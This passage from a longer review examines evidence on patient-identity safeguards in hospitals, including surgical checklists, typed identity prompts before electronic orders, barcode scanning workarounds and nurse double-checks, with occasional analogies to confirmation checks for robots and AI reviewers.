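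The results for single hospitals give some idea of why. At one hospital in a poorer country, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. Wound infections account for the whole drop, and the share of patients who got their antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96% over the same period, so the checklist seems to have worked as a reminder. At one hospital in a rich country, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, although staff carried out all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked in 94% of operations both before and after the checklist was introduced. Something else must have helped there, possibly the new team briefings, an improvement already under way, chance, or the Hawthorne effect, in which people perform better because they know they are being studied. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the results, but the teams knew about the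 study either way.

A before-and-after comparison can make a checklist appear to have caused an improvement that had already begun, as happened with the Universal Protocol in Peoria. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a stepped-wedge trial, a design that guards better against this error. Five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist one after another, in random order, three to four weeks apart. On most dates during the roll-out, some specialties were using the checklist and others weren't, so the researchers could separate its effect from a general trend.

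Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5% of the 2,263 in which staff completed all three parts of the checklist. Including the 820 operations in which staff skipped some or all of it, the rate was 12.4%, which implies a rate of roughly 15% for those 820. That is still well below 19.9%, so either part of a checklist does some good or something else was improving as well. Orthopaedic operations also rose from 33% of the sample to 55%, but the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for specialty, age, illness and date.

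### No clear benefit in Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each adopted a checklist. They found no significant change in deaths or complications.

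| Study | Operations or patients, before and after | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight countries | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Haugen and colleagues, Norway | 2,212 and 3,083 | 1.6% to 1.0%, not significant | 19.9% to 12.4% |
| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 109,341 and 106,370 | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant | 3.86% to 3.82%, not significant |

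Gawande, a surgeon whose team helped WHO develop the checklist, replied in *When checklists work and when they don't* that the Ontario study was too small and too short. A fifth of the procedures were eye operations, in which patients hardly ever die, and in US veterans' hospitals deaths had taken three months to start falling after a similar programme began.

According to the study's abstract, reprinted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, the confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. Gawande is right that this range includes a worthwhile benefit, but it excludes the near-halving of deaths seen in the eight hospitals. For complications, the interval excludes a fall of more than about 10%, whereas Haynes and colleagues found a fall of 36%. So the size of the study can't explain the difference,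 although the short follow-up might.

Ontario's hospitals may have had little left to improve. According to a summary on PSNet, their patients did about as well before the checklist as patients in earlier studies did after it. Urbach and colleagues add that hospital accreditors had long required site marking and identity checks, and that North American surgical teams had monitored oxygen levels for decades. The eight-hospital study only partly supports this explanation. In its richer hospitals, which included Toronto General in Ontario, the fall in deaths could have been due to chance, but complications fell significantly, from 10.3% to 7.1%.

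Urbach's group also faults the earlier studies. Staff tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die, so a study that counts only operations with a completed list will overstate the list's benefit. *Compliance of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist at a Pediatric Surgical Unit* (Bajracharya, Shrestha and colleagues, 2021) found no complications among 103 operations with a full checklist at a unit in Nepal, and 18 among the other 164. But emergencies made up 11% of the first group and 43% of the second. The group's objection applies to the headline figure from Norway, though much less to the figure of 12.4%. It doesn't apply to Haynes and colleagues, who enrolled every eligible patient in the study rooms whether or not the team finished the list.

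Supporters of the checklist mostly blame the way Ontario introduced it. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher who wrote the editorial accompanying the study, thought many teams had not used it. Of the hospitals that sent in their list, 90% had a standard version with no local changes, and Leape took this as a sign that the staff had never sat down together to work out how they would use it. Gawande notes that Ontario's programme included no team training. Their explanation is plausible, but it remains a guess because the researchers had nobody in the operating rooms to see what the teams did. Urbach and colleagues complain that few critics even considered that the checklist itself might not work.

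Places that gave hospitals more help do report better results, which both sides discuss in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues), a 2019 BMJ debate. In Scotland, where a national programme supported the checklist for years, deaths after surgery fell by 39%, with no such change among patients who didn't have operations. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training, but not in the state's other hospitals. Urbach and Dimick answer that the state as a whole saw no benefit, and that hospitals able to finish such a programme differ from the rest in many ways. Haynes and Gawande accept that teams able to improve are the most likely to use a checklist well, but say that even motivated teams need a tool.

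The two sides are closer than the title of the debate suggests. Neither defends mandating a checklist without training, and nobody can say how much of the benefit in Scotland or South Carolina came from the checklist and how much from the training around it.

### What staff record and what cameras show

In the first half of 2013, almost all of Ontario's 97 large community hospitals claimed to have completed the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. According to Gawande, British hospitals made similar claims, but observers found that staff followed the critical elements in just 9% of cases.

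In a Copenhagen study, *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) watched recordings of 45 gynaecological operations from 2021, then compared them with what the circulating nurse had ticked on the computer. They counted an item as done in a recording if anyone said it aloud at the right time.

| Pause | Items ticked in the record | Items spoken on video |
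|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 80% | 40% |
| Time-out | 95% | 47% |
| Sign-out | 92% | 57% |
| All three | 89% | 47% |

Every team held a sign-in and a time-out, so an audit that checked only whether the pauses took place would have found full compliance. The typical time-out lasted 42 seconds. In 31 of the 45 records, the nurse had ticked the same 12 of the 15 sign-in items, as one would expect from someone working down a screen. No team repeated a pause when a new member came in partway through.

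The spoken figure may be too low, because a nurse can glance at a wristband without saying so, or too high, because the staff had agreed to be filmed. The sample is also small and comes from one room. But studies elsewhere also found that the pause usually takes place and that much of its content is left out. At a New Zealand hospital whose results Bajracharya and colleagues cite, observers saw a sign-in in 99% of operations and a time-out in 94%, but a sign-out in only 2%. When teams did hold the time-out, they covered 69% of its items on average. Surgical Safety Technologies' *The OR Black Box* reports on the largest set of recordings, which covers 3,879 planned operations at one hospital. Every team held a time-out and 98% of the staff present paid attention, yet the score for completing its items was 61%. The company sells the recording system, so it has an interest in showing that hospitals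 need one.

A ticked box is therefore poor evidence that anyone made a comparison. An "identity confirmed" entry in a robot's log would be equally poor evidence if someone created it by pressing a button. A log with the two record numbers and the time of each scan would be harder to fill in without looking.

### How the check decays

In 2005 Toft and Mascie-Taylor used the term "involuntary automaticity" for repeating a checking task so often that one does it without conscious attention. They treated it as a hazard of how hospitals organise work. A nurse who has read out "left knee" and heard "yes" two thousand times may go through the exchange correctly without taking in either the question or the answer. Stahel and colleagues gave a similar warning about the Universal Protocol, citing a Pennsylvania review that found 31 cases of wrong-site surgery despite a formal time-out. More recently,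 Rennie and colleagues recorded 212 blood-vessel procedures in Belgium and found a gap between the time-outs staff reported and those on the video. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) describes the researchers' suggestion that habit had degraded into box-ticking. However, video can't show whether someone is thinking, and a team that was short of time or thought the checklist pointless would look much the same.

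Rare errors are harder to notice, even for people who are trying to find them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 by asking volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, because they gave up the search sooner. Surgical teams encounter a wrong site a thousand times less often than the volunteers encountered a tool in the 1% condition. Comparing a name with a wristband is easier than searching a cluttered picture, so teams may not miss more than 30% of errors. But rarity still makes misses more likely, because after many uneventful time-outs the team comes to expect that the answer will be yes.

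Extra items compete with the identity check for attention. By 2009 some hospitals had added antibiotics and blood clot prevention to the time-out, and Stahel and colleagues objected that this diluted its purpose. The Copenhagen department had lengthened WHO's list from 19 items to 28. Its teams spoke 40% of the 15 sign-in items, 47% of the 8 time-out items and 57% of the 5 sign-out items. This fits with teams skipping a larger share of longer lists, although staff setting up equipment and walking in and out also disrupted the sign-in. In the time-out, teams spoke the identity items more often than most others.

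Dropping the extra items would remove the antibiotic reminder, which has some of the best evidence on the list. In the eight hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics on time rose from 56% to 83%, and wound infections fell from 6.2% to 3.4%. A hospital could keep both the reminder and a short final check by asking about antibiotics earlier and using the last few seconds before the cut to confirm only the patient, site and procedure.

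Sharing a check among several people can also make each of them less likely to do it. *A survey of surgical team members' perceptions of near misses* (Haugen, Murugesh and colleagues, 2013) covered 275 staff at a Norwegian hospital in 2009, before the hospital introduced the checklist. Although 63% said that confirming the patient, site and procedure was the whole team's job, only the nurse anaesthetists routinely checked who the patient was. The others seemed to rely on the ward and on the scan at the entrance to the operating rooms. That trust was not always justified, since 19% of the staff had seen the wrong patient brought into an operating room. The survey can't prove that people neglected the check because they shared it.

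The last safeguard is a person who notices something odd and says so. In the same survey, 96% of operating room nurses remembered being unsure of the correct site, compared with 58% of surgeons, so doubt was more common among those with less authority. Voicing that doubt can prevent an error. Haugen and colleagues cite a study of 1,050 surgeons in which 173 had been about to operate on the wrong site when someone warned them, and 217 had operated on the wrong site at least once.

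Several things discourage such warnings. In Copenhagen, a gynaecologist spoke the time-out in 43 of the 45 operations, so a nurse with a doubt would usually have had to interrupt a doctor. In Belgium, surgeons who had performed more procedures were less likely to complete the checklist, and Turley and Brindle argue that junior staff follow the surgeon's example. The most useful number would be how many doubts people kept to themselves, but it is the hardest to collect, and none of these studies measured it.

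### What slows the decay

The best-tested remedy is to watch teams do the check and tell them at once how it went. PSNet's *Remote video auditing with real-time feedback in an academic surgical suite* (2017) describes how Overdyk and colleagues put cameras in operating rooms, had remote auditors monitor them, and chose at random which rooms would get live feedback. Patient Safety Solutions reports that feedback multiplied the odds of a compliant time-out by 3.37, sign-in by 2.75 and sign-out by 2.4. If half of all time-outs had been compliant without feedback, about 77% would have been with it. These figures measure whether teams followed the routine, and it is an assumption that following it more often leads to fewer wrong-site operations.

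Changing the form of the list seems to matter less. Teams used a paper checklist in 70 of the Belgian time-outs and an electronic one in 142. Those with the electronic version covered fewer items, but the researchers found no significant difference in how well the teams communicated or how engaged they were.

Coaching may work by changing how people treat each other. In surveys at the South Carolina hospitals that finished the programme, communication improved by 12% and coordination by 3%. Deaths fell most in the hospitals where teamwork improved most. Haynes and Gawande take this as a sign that the checklist works by improving teamwork, but the pattern could also mean that well-run hospitals improve at everything.

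Psychology experiments offer a more specific remedy for rare errors. In 2007 Wolfe's group tried several ways to make volunteers find rare targets more reliably, and most failed. The group succeeded by interrupting the task with short bouts in which targets were common and the volunteers learned after each picture whether they had been right. The volunteers then stayed alert for a while after the targets became rare again. A hospital could imitate this only in drills, for instance by giving a team a consent form for the wrong leg and seeing who objects. It would be easier with the people who approve a robot's actions, because an engineer can slip a false request into their queue and cancel the action whatever they answer.

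## Retyping the patient's identity before an electronic order

Doctors order drugs and tests for the wrong patient far more often than surgeons operate on the wrong site, and the hospital's computer logs every order. Researchers have therefore been able to assign clinicians to different checks at random and count the mistakes, which was impractical for the time-out.

### How an order reaches the wrong patient

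A doctor places an electronic order by opening a patient's record and choosing a drug, scan or blood test, and the order goes to whoever's record is open. Suppose a doctor has decided to give Mrs. Lind insulin, but a nurse asks about Mr. Brandt's blood results. The doctor opens Mr. Brandt's record, answers the question and then enters the insulin with his record still open, so the order goes to him. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a clinician ordered psychiatric drugs for a newborn after mistaking his name, "MC Jane Doe" (MC for "male child"), for his mother's.

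Surveys and focus groups first suggested that most wrong-patient orders happened because doctors clicked on the name next to the one they wanted. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, got better evidence by telephoning clinicians soon after the mistake. Interruptions accounted for 80.6% of the wrong orders and neighbouring names for only 10.6%, according to Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*.

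It is less clear whether similarities between patients add to the risk. *Risk factors for wrong-patient medication orders in the emergency department* (Krummrey, Sauter and Hautz, 2024) found more errors between patients of the same sex in nearby rooms, but no significant effect of similar names or ages. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) cites earlier studies in which similar surnames and ages did matter.

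*Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures to Capture Violations* (Adelman, 2022) reports that 97% of the wrong-patient orders discussed in later interviews were slips or lapses. The doctor had the right plan but carried it out in the wrong record. Unlike a surgical team misled by a wrong consent form, the doctor already knows which patient the order is for, so a check only has to prompt the doctor to recall it.

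### Counting the orders that doctors take back

Hospitals that relied on voluntary reports each learned of about nine wrong-patient orders a year. Adelman's team found thousands by searching the log for a pattern they called "retract and reorder", in which a clinician places an order, cancels it within 10 minutes, and places the same order for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. In the insulin example, the doctor notices Mr. Brandt's name, cancels the order and enters it again for Mrs. Lind.

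In telephone interviews, 170 of the 223 events that fit this pattern were confirmed as wrong-patient orders (76.2%, 95% confidence interval 70.6% to 81.9%). Some of the others were coincidences, such as when a doctor cancelled a duplicate order and then ordered the same thing for another patient. When Adelman repeated the exercise with different software in another hospital system, 188 of 245 events (76.7%) were errors. Extending the time limit for withdrawal to 30 minutes added 84 events, but only 24 were errors, so the shorter limit produces fewer false positives. The repeat interviews took place on weekdays during office hours, and errors made overnight may be different.

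By this measure, clinicians at the four hospitals in the first study placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact*, which describes the work of Adelman's group, reports that one in six clinicians made this mistake and one in 37 inpatients had an order placed for them that was meant for someone else.

### A click against a few typed characters

From December 2010 to June 2011, Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three versions of the ordering system and followed 901,776 ordering sessions. The control group had no extra check. In the second group, a pop-up showed the name, sex and age from the open record, and the clinician clicked once to confirm them. In the third, the order screen stayed locked until the clinician typed the patient's initials, sex and age.

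| Check | Odds of a retract-and-reorder event, compared with no check (95% confidence interval) | Fall in events | Estimated fall in real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One click | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) | 16% | about 21% |
| Typing initials, sex and age | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.71) | 40% | about 52% |

The last column roughly corrects for the nearly one quarter of events that were not wrong-patient orders, which an identity check could not have prevented. If the number of those events stayed the same, the real errors must have fallen by a larger percentage than the total. The two confidence intervals don't overlap, so the advantage of typing is unlikely to be due to chance.

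The one-click pop-up has the same weakness as the ward robot's "are you sure?" prompt, because a doctor who believes that Mrs. Lind's record is open can click without reading the name. If the doctor has to type the patient's initials, sex and age instead, the doctor enters Mrs. Lind's, and the computer compares them with the record that is actually open, Mr. Brandt's. The computer stops the order because the details don't match, even if the doctor hasn't read anything on the screen.

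Retyping works only if the doctor types from memory. If Mr. Brandt's name and age are visible behind the prompt, the doctor can copy them, and they will match even if the wrong record is open. The reason for a drug is harder to copy. Galanter, Falck and Burns (2013) tested alerts that required the clinician to enter an appropriate diagnosis, and the alerts caught some wrong-patient orders. To order insulin in the wrong record, the doctor would have to enter diabetes for a man who doesn't have it.

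Typing also takes longer than clicking, so part of the benefit may come from the delay. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) tested a forced pause without typing in five New York emergency departments. At the start of each ordering session, the doctor had to wait 2.5 seconds before confirming the patient's identity. Near misses fell by 30%, and the fall held up when inpatients were used as a comparison group. That is nearly twice the effect of Adelman's click, but the comparison is loose because the study wasn't randomised and emergency departments differ from wards. To separate the effect of typing from that of delay, a study would have to compare five seconds of typing with five seconds of waiting.

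Two smaller projects also support typing, though less firmly. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a Bronx hospital where doctors typed the patient's initials and year of birth. The system allowed one retry in case of a typo and blocked the order after a second wrong answer. Near misses in the department fell from about six a week to four. The published percentages imply that near misses in the rest of the health system rose from about 10 a week to 17 over the same period, so counts this small evidently vary a lot for reasons other than the typing check.

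AHRQ PSNet reports that wrong-patient orders in newborn intensive care fell 61.1% after a hospital combined retyping with more distinctive temporary names, such as "Wendysgirl" instead of "Babygirl". In a separate study by Adelman's group, the names alone cut near misses by 36%. If the names had the same effect at this hospital, retyping cut the remaining errors by about 39%, close to the result of the randomised trial.

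### What a few seconds cost

Doctors in Green's study spent an average of 4.2 seconds per prompt. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the prompts added 2.1 minutes per shift and that errors fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders. Because so few orders are wrong, doctors spent 1.5 hours answering roughly 1,300 prompts for each near miss prevented. Robert Wears titled his accompanying editorial "'Just a Few Seconds of Your Time…' at Least 130 Million Times a Year". At 4.2 seconds each, that many prompts would take about 150,000 hours.

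In Adelman's trial, typing prevented two and a half times as many near misses as clicking. Typing therefore takes less time per near miss prevented only if it takes less than two and a half times as long as clicking. If a click takes one second and typing takes five, typing takes twice as much time per near miss prevented. A hospital could reasonably accept the extra time for insulin or chemotherapy and use a quicker check when a doctor orders a routine blood test.

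### Changes that ask the doctor nothing

Letting doctors open only one record at a time is unlikely to reduce these errors much, even if interruptions cause most of them. US government guidance recommended this restriction in 2016, mainly on expert opinion. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019) reports a randomised trial in which 3,356 clinicians could open either one record or up to four. The restricted group made wrong-patient errors in 90.7 of every 100,000 ordering sessions and the other group in 88.0, which is not a significant difference. The confidence interval runs from a 10% fall in the odds of an error under the restriction to a 20% rise.

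The trial provides less evidence about whether having several records open is dangerous in itself, because clinicians who were allowed four open records completed two-thirds of their sessions with only one open. Under the restriction, a doctor still has to switch back to the right patient after an interruption, and nothing checks that this has happened, which may explain the result. Weatherford and colleagues add that doctors under such limits used colleagues' log-ins or gave orders by word of mouth. The revised guidance drops the limit.

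In the same trial, clinicians made about 185 errors per 100,000 sessions with inpatients but only 8 with outpatients. An identity prompt would therefore be more useful for inpatients, whose sessions are about 23 times as likely to involve an error.

The revised guidance strongly recommends displaying a photograph of the patient in the record, a check that requires no answer. In 2018 a Boston emergency department began a campaign to photograph patients at registration. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, analysed nearly 2.6 million orders. Doctors placed 23% of them with a photograph on display. There were 133 near misses per 100,000 orders with a photograph and 186 without. After the researchers adjusted for severity of illness and other differences, the odds of a near miss were 43% lower with a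 photograph, about the same effect as retyping the patient's identity. The cameras and accessories cost less than $1,600.

Staff did not assign the photographs at random. They photographed fewer of the sickest patients, and doctors made fewer wrong-patient errors with those patients, which would make photographs look less useful than they are. Other differences could have the opposite effect. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds of these events for patients with photographs in a children's hospital system, also without randomisation. The results are consistent enough to justify an inexpensive measure, and a doctor who has just examined Mrs. Lind should notice a man's face at the top of the record.

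### What near misses leave out

None of these studies shows that fewer patients were harmed. The measure counts mistakes that the clinician soon corrected, and when the clinician doesn't notice a mistake, a pharmacist or a bedside barcode scan may still stop the drug. Spector and colleagues defend using near misses as a substitute for harmful errors, arguing that the two have the same causes and that near misses are up to 100 times as common as errors that reach a patient. If that ratio is 100 and a prompt prevents both kinds equally well, Green's 1.5 hours per near miss prevented is equivalent to 150 hours per prevented error that would have reached a patient.

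A prompt may not prevent both kinds equally well, though. It may only reveal mistakes that the doctor would have noticed a minute later, which lowers the count without helping any patient. But some doctors never look at the name again after placing an order, and for them the prompt may be the last chance to notice a mistake. The count could also fall because doctors trusted the prompt and stopped rereading their orders. They would then withdraw fewer of the wrong ones, and the hospital would appear safer while more wrong orders went through. Photographs could misleadingly raise the count by helping doctors notice errors after placing the order.

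The benefit may also fade. With Green's prompt, near misses initially fell by 30%, and two years later they were still 24.8% below their original level. Adelman's trial ran for about seven months and the Bronx project for eight weeks, too short to show whether doctors learn to type the details without thinking.

### When prompts multiply

An identity prompt adds to the warnings that doctors already receive about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate orders. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug safety alerts in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Most overrides are correct where most alerts are false, but doctors admit that the number of alerts also leads them to ignore some that could have been useful.

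Locking the screen prevents an override, but the doctor can still complete the check without thinking. The clinicians in Garrod and colleagues' review complained of long sequences of clicks and of slow systems that led them to click inattentively. One described relying on the pharmacist to catch mistakes in hurried orders. Each added check can therefore weaken the others, so a hospital has reason to use few prompts and to choose the kind that works best. Adelman's trial favours checks that make the actor type the identifying fact over checks that only ask for a click to confirm it. Typing has this advantage only if the actor knows the fact and doesn't copy it from the record being checked.

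## Barcode scanning and the second nurse

A correctly ordered drug can still be given to the wrong patient, and the bedside is the last place to prevent this. Hospitals check there by scanning the patient's wristband and the drug's label to see that they match, or by having a second nurse review the drug and the order before the first nurse gives the dose. Errors at this stage are far more common than wrong-site surgery, so researchers can count them by watching nurses work. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, the plan for a British evaluation, cites an estimate of 37 million errors a year in giving drugs in English hospitals, about 2.8 million of them moderate or severe in terms of harm.

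### What the scanner compares

*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) describes how nurses give drugs using barcode scanning. The nurse scans a staff badge to log in, fetches the drug and compares its label with the patient's orders on the screen. The nurse then scans the barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband, gives the drug and records the dose. The computer uses the wristband code to find the patient's orders and the drug code to identify the product and strength. If no current order matches, it sounds an alarm or shows a warning.

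Scanning Mrs. Lind's bag at Mr. Brandt's bedside would set off the alarm, because he has no order for it. The nurse could then look for Mrs. Lind, or override the alarm, enter a reason and start the pump. The scan in these systems is therefore a verification but not a forcing function.

In *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010), Poon and colleagues studied an academic medical centre as it introduced scanning together with an electronic record of each dose. They compared error rates on hospital units before and after the change and judged which errors could have harmed the patient.

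| What went wrong | Without scanning | With scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in giving drugs, apart from timing | 11.5% of doses | 6.8% of doses |
| Those errors that could have caused harm | 3.1% of doses | 1.6% of doses |
| Errors in copying out orders | 6.1% of orders | none |

Scanning cannot explain the last row. Copying errors disappeared because doctors' orders went directly into the electronic record and nobody had to copy them. The electronic record may also explain part of the improvement in the other two rows. The study was not randomised and measured potential harm, so it can't show how many patients were spared an injury. The British evaluation plan cites four later reviews that also suggest fewer errors of patient, drug, dose and route, though results varied widely between studies.

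Scanning doesn't seem to slow nurses down much. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* (Barakat and Franklin, 2020) compared two similar surgical wards in a British hospital, one with scanners and one without. Drug rounds took about the same time on both. Nurses checked the identity of only 74% of patients on the ward without scanners, and a higher percentage on the ward where they had to scan.

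### Spare wristbands on the doorjamb

Between 2003 and 2006, Koppel and colleagues observed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed computer logs at five hospitals. They found 15 kinds of workarounds, which are ways of working that depart from the rules or from what the designers intended.

In one of them, staff made extra copies of patients' barcodes and stuck them on carts, doorjambs, supply cupboards and the scanner. Some nurses wore the copies on belt rings or on their sleeves. The computer records a scan of a copy as a scan of the patient. If Mrs. Lind's code is still on the doorjamb after Mr. Brandt has moved in, a nurse who scans it will get a match with Mrs. Lind's medication bag, and the log will record a correct identification when Mr. Brandt gets her drug.

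Other workarounds kept the scan but separated it from giving the drug. Some nurses carried several patients' drugs at once, so they could scan the right wristband and then pick up the wrong tablets. When the computer cart didn't fit into the room, the nurse scanned the wristband at the bedside while any warning appeared on a screen in the corridor. Nurses also muted alarms to let patients sleep, and recorded doses as given before the patient had swallowed them.

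Koppel and colleagues found no malice in any of the workarounds, which they traced to 31 causes. Patients' wristbands got soaked, chewed or cut off. Batteries died and wireless connections dropped. The pharmacy might send two 20 mg tablets when the scanner would accept only the code for a 40 mg one. Some drug barcodes were unreadable because they were covered by a label reminding staff to scan. A few shortcuts may have been good for the patient, such as giving an urgent drug without stopping to scan. Koppel and colleagues concluded that more rules might not help, and that following the procedure should almost always be easier than working around it.

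Many of these causes persist. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, describes wristband printers that often failed, laptops that other staff had borrowed and liquid medicines that dripped over their barcodes. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interviews and observations, also lists missing or unusable codes on drugs and wristbands.

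### How often nurses skip the scan

In December 2005, nurses at four of the hospitals in Koppel's study overrode the drug check for 10.3% of doses and the patient check 4.2% of the times they gave a patient drugs. In 3,631 of the 6,035 patient-check overrides, the recorded reason was a missing or unreadable wristband. In those cases the check could not confirm the patient's identity, but the system let the nurse continue as if it had.

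The same hospitals later counted 23,828 alerts in a year, about 2,000 a month, that apparently led a nurse to change the drug or the patient. This is a strong argument for scanning, although nobody knows how many of the mistakes would have caused harm. In the month that Koppel and colleagues analysed, there were about 38,000 overrides, or 19 for every alert that apparently changed what a nurse did. Most of these overrides were probably for correct doses with a bad barcode, and such false alarms wear down attention to real ones.

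Hospitals now report much better figures. The Leapfrog Group, a US organisation that grades hospitals on safety, asks them to scan both the patient and the drug for 95% of doses. Healthcare Innovation's *Room for Improvement in Bar Code Administration, Leapfrog Report Finds* (2018) reported that 34.5% of hospitals fully met Leapfrog's standard, and TechTarget gives 93% for 2025. Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) also requires at least six of eight practices for preventing workarounds, so the group evidently doesn't consider a high scanning rate enough.

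If a hospital fully scans 95% of doses, the other 5% are unlikely to be typical. Nurses skip the scan in emergencies, when a wristband is missing or when a patient is in isolation. If these doses were five times as likely to be wrong as scanned ones, they would account for about 21% of the errors. The scanning rate also includes scans of wristbands attached to a doorjamb instead of the patient's wrist.

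Some units fall far below the standard. In *Efforts Used to Increase Nursing Barcode Scan Rates on a Burn Unit*, Thielges, Rogers and Thibodeau (2025) wanted every nurse to scan both codes at least 95% of the time, but compliance in the first three months of 2024 was 58%, 33% and 50%. The unit is not typical, since they started the project because these figures were low. In British hospitals, *Complexities and capabilities of Scan4Safety in NHS hospitals* found that some staff didn't scan at all and others scanned items after using them, which can complete the record but can't prevent a mistake.

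### What the second nurse adds

Nurses were double-checking drugs long before hospitals had scanners. In a 2021 study discussed by Patient Safety Solutions, Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children at a Sydney hospital. The hospital required a second nurse to check most drugs, and its policy explained in detail that the two should check separately and not tell each other what to expect.

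Nurses almost always asked a colleague to check the dose, but the two rarely checked it independently as the policy required. Of the 3,563 doses that required a double-check, 3,296 (92.5%) got a primed check, in which the first nurse shared details that the second was supposed to verify. Only 36 (1%) got an independent check. The remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none.

The observers found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without. These rates are high because the researchers counted every departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Errors that could have caused moderate or serious harm affected about 11% of the double-checked doses and 13% of the others. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35%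 lower to 21% higher. With only 231 doses for comparison, the study can't rule out a useful benefit. It also provides little evidence about wrong-patient errors, because the researchers' definition of a double-check didn't include the two nurses confirming the patient's identity.

Results were better when nurses chose to double-check a drug without the policy requiring it, with the odds of an error 29% lower (95% confidence interval 5% to 46%). Nurses with less than two years' experience did this most, so they may have been asking for help when unsure, which would direct the checks to the doses that needed them. Alternatively, careful nurses may both ask for more checks and make fewer errors.

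Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. The researchers estimated that this cost the hospital about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year, money that could buy many working scanners and wristband printers.

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) had already looked for better evidence in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and found little. They identified 13 studies and rated three as good. Of those three, one from a Finnish hospital linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no significant effect, and one measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients, and only three said whether and how they distinguished independent from primed checks. A hospital that finds no benefit from double-checking therefore can't tell whether the practice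 doesn't work or its nurses rarely did it.

The good-quality study that found no significant effect was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. When the researchers planted a wrong dose, 9% of the pairs who used a single check noticed it, compared with 33% of those told to double-check. Most pairs therefore missed the error even with a double check. The difference between the groups is large, but with so few pairs it could be due to chance, and the two groups handled different drugs.

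### The arithmetic of a second check

People expect a great deal from a second check because they multiply the two miss rates. If each of two nurses misses 10% of wrong doses, it seems that only 1% will get past both. The 10% figure is realistic, since Patient Safety Solutions reports that supervisors who check someone else's work in other industries may miss 10% or more of the errors.

The multiplication is valid only if the second nurse is as likely to notice an error that the first has missed as any other error. In general, the share of errors that gets through is

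(share the first check misses) × (share of those that the second check also misses).

The second factor is rarely as low as 10%. The table follows 1,000 wrong doses through two checks.

| How the second check behaves | Missed by the first nurse | Share of those also missed by the second | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its misses are unrelated to the first nurse's | 100 | 10% | 10 (1%) |
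| It misses half of what the first nurse missed | 100 | 50% | 50 (5%) |
| It repeats the first nurse's answer | 100 | 100% | 100 (10%) |
| It misses half, and the first nurse has become careless | 200 | 50% | 100 (10%) |

In the last row, patients are no safer than with one careful nurse, even though the second nurse catches 100 errors, which looks impressive in an audit.

Priming and deference can make two nurses miss the same errors, just as they can in a surgical time-out. A nurse who hears "this is 5 mg of morphine, can you check it?" tends to see 5 mg on the syringe. Westbrook and colleagues note that some second nurses in the simulation with 43 pairs falsely reassured a colleague who had expressed concerns. If both nurses work from the same wrong order, their separate calculations can match and still be wrong.

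Nurses who check a dose separately still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose 90% of wrong doses are easy to spot and each nurse misses 2% of them, while the other 10% involve look-alike labels and each nurse misses 82%. Each nurse then misses 10% of wrong doses overall. Both nurses will miss about 6.8%, nearly seven times the 1% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates, and almost all of those will involve look-alike labels. A third nurse would have trouble with the same labels. The same reasoning applies to a second AI model that checks the first.

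A randomised simulation published in March 2026 measured how much an independent double-check adds. In 41 sessions, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave drugs with planted errors, using either a single check or an independent double-check. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and double-checks caught 77.7%. If the nurses' misses had been unrelated, two checks would have caught about 89%, so adding a second nurse produced roughly half the expected gain.

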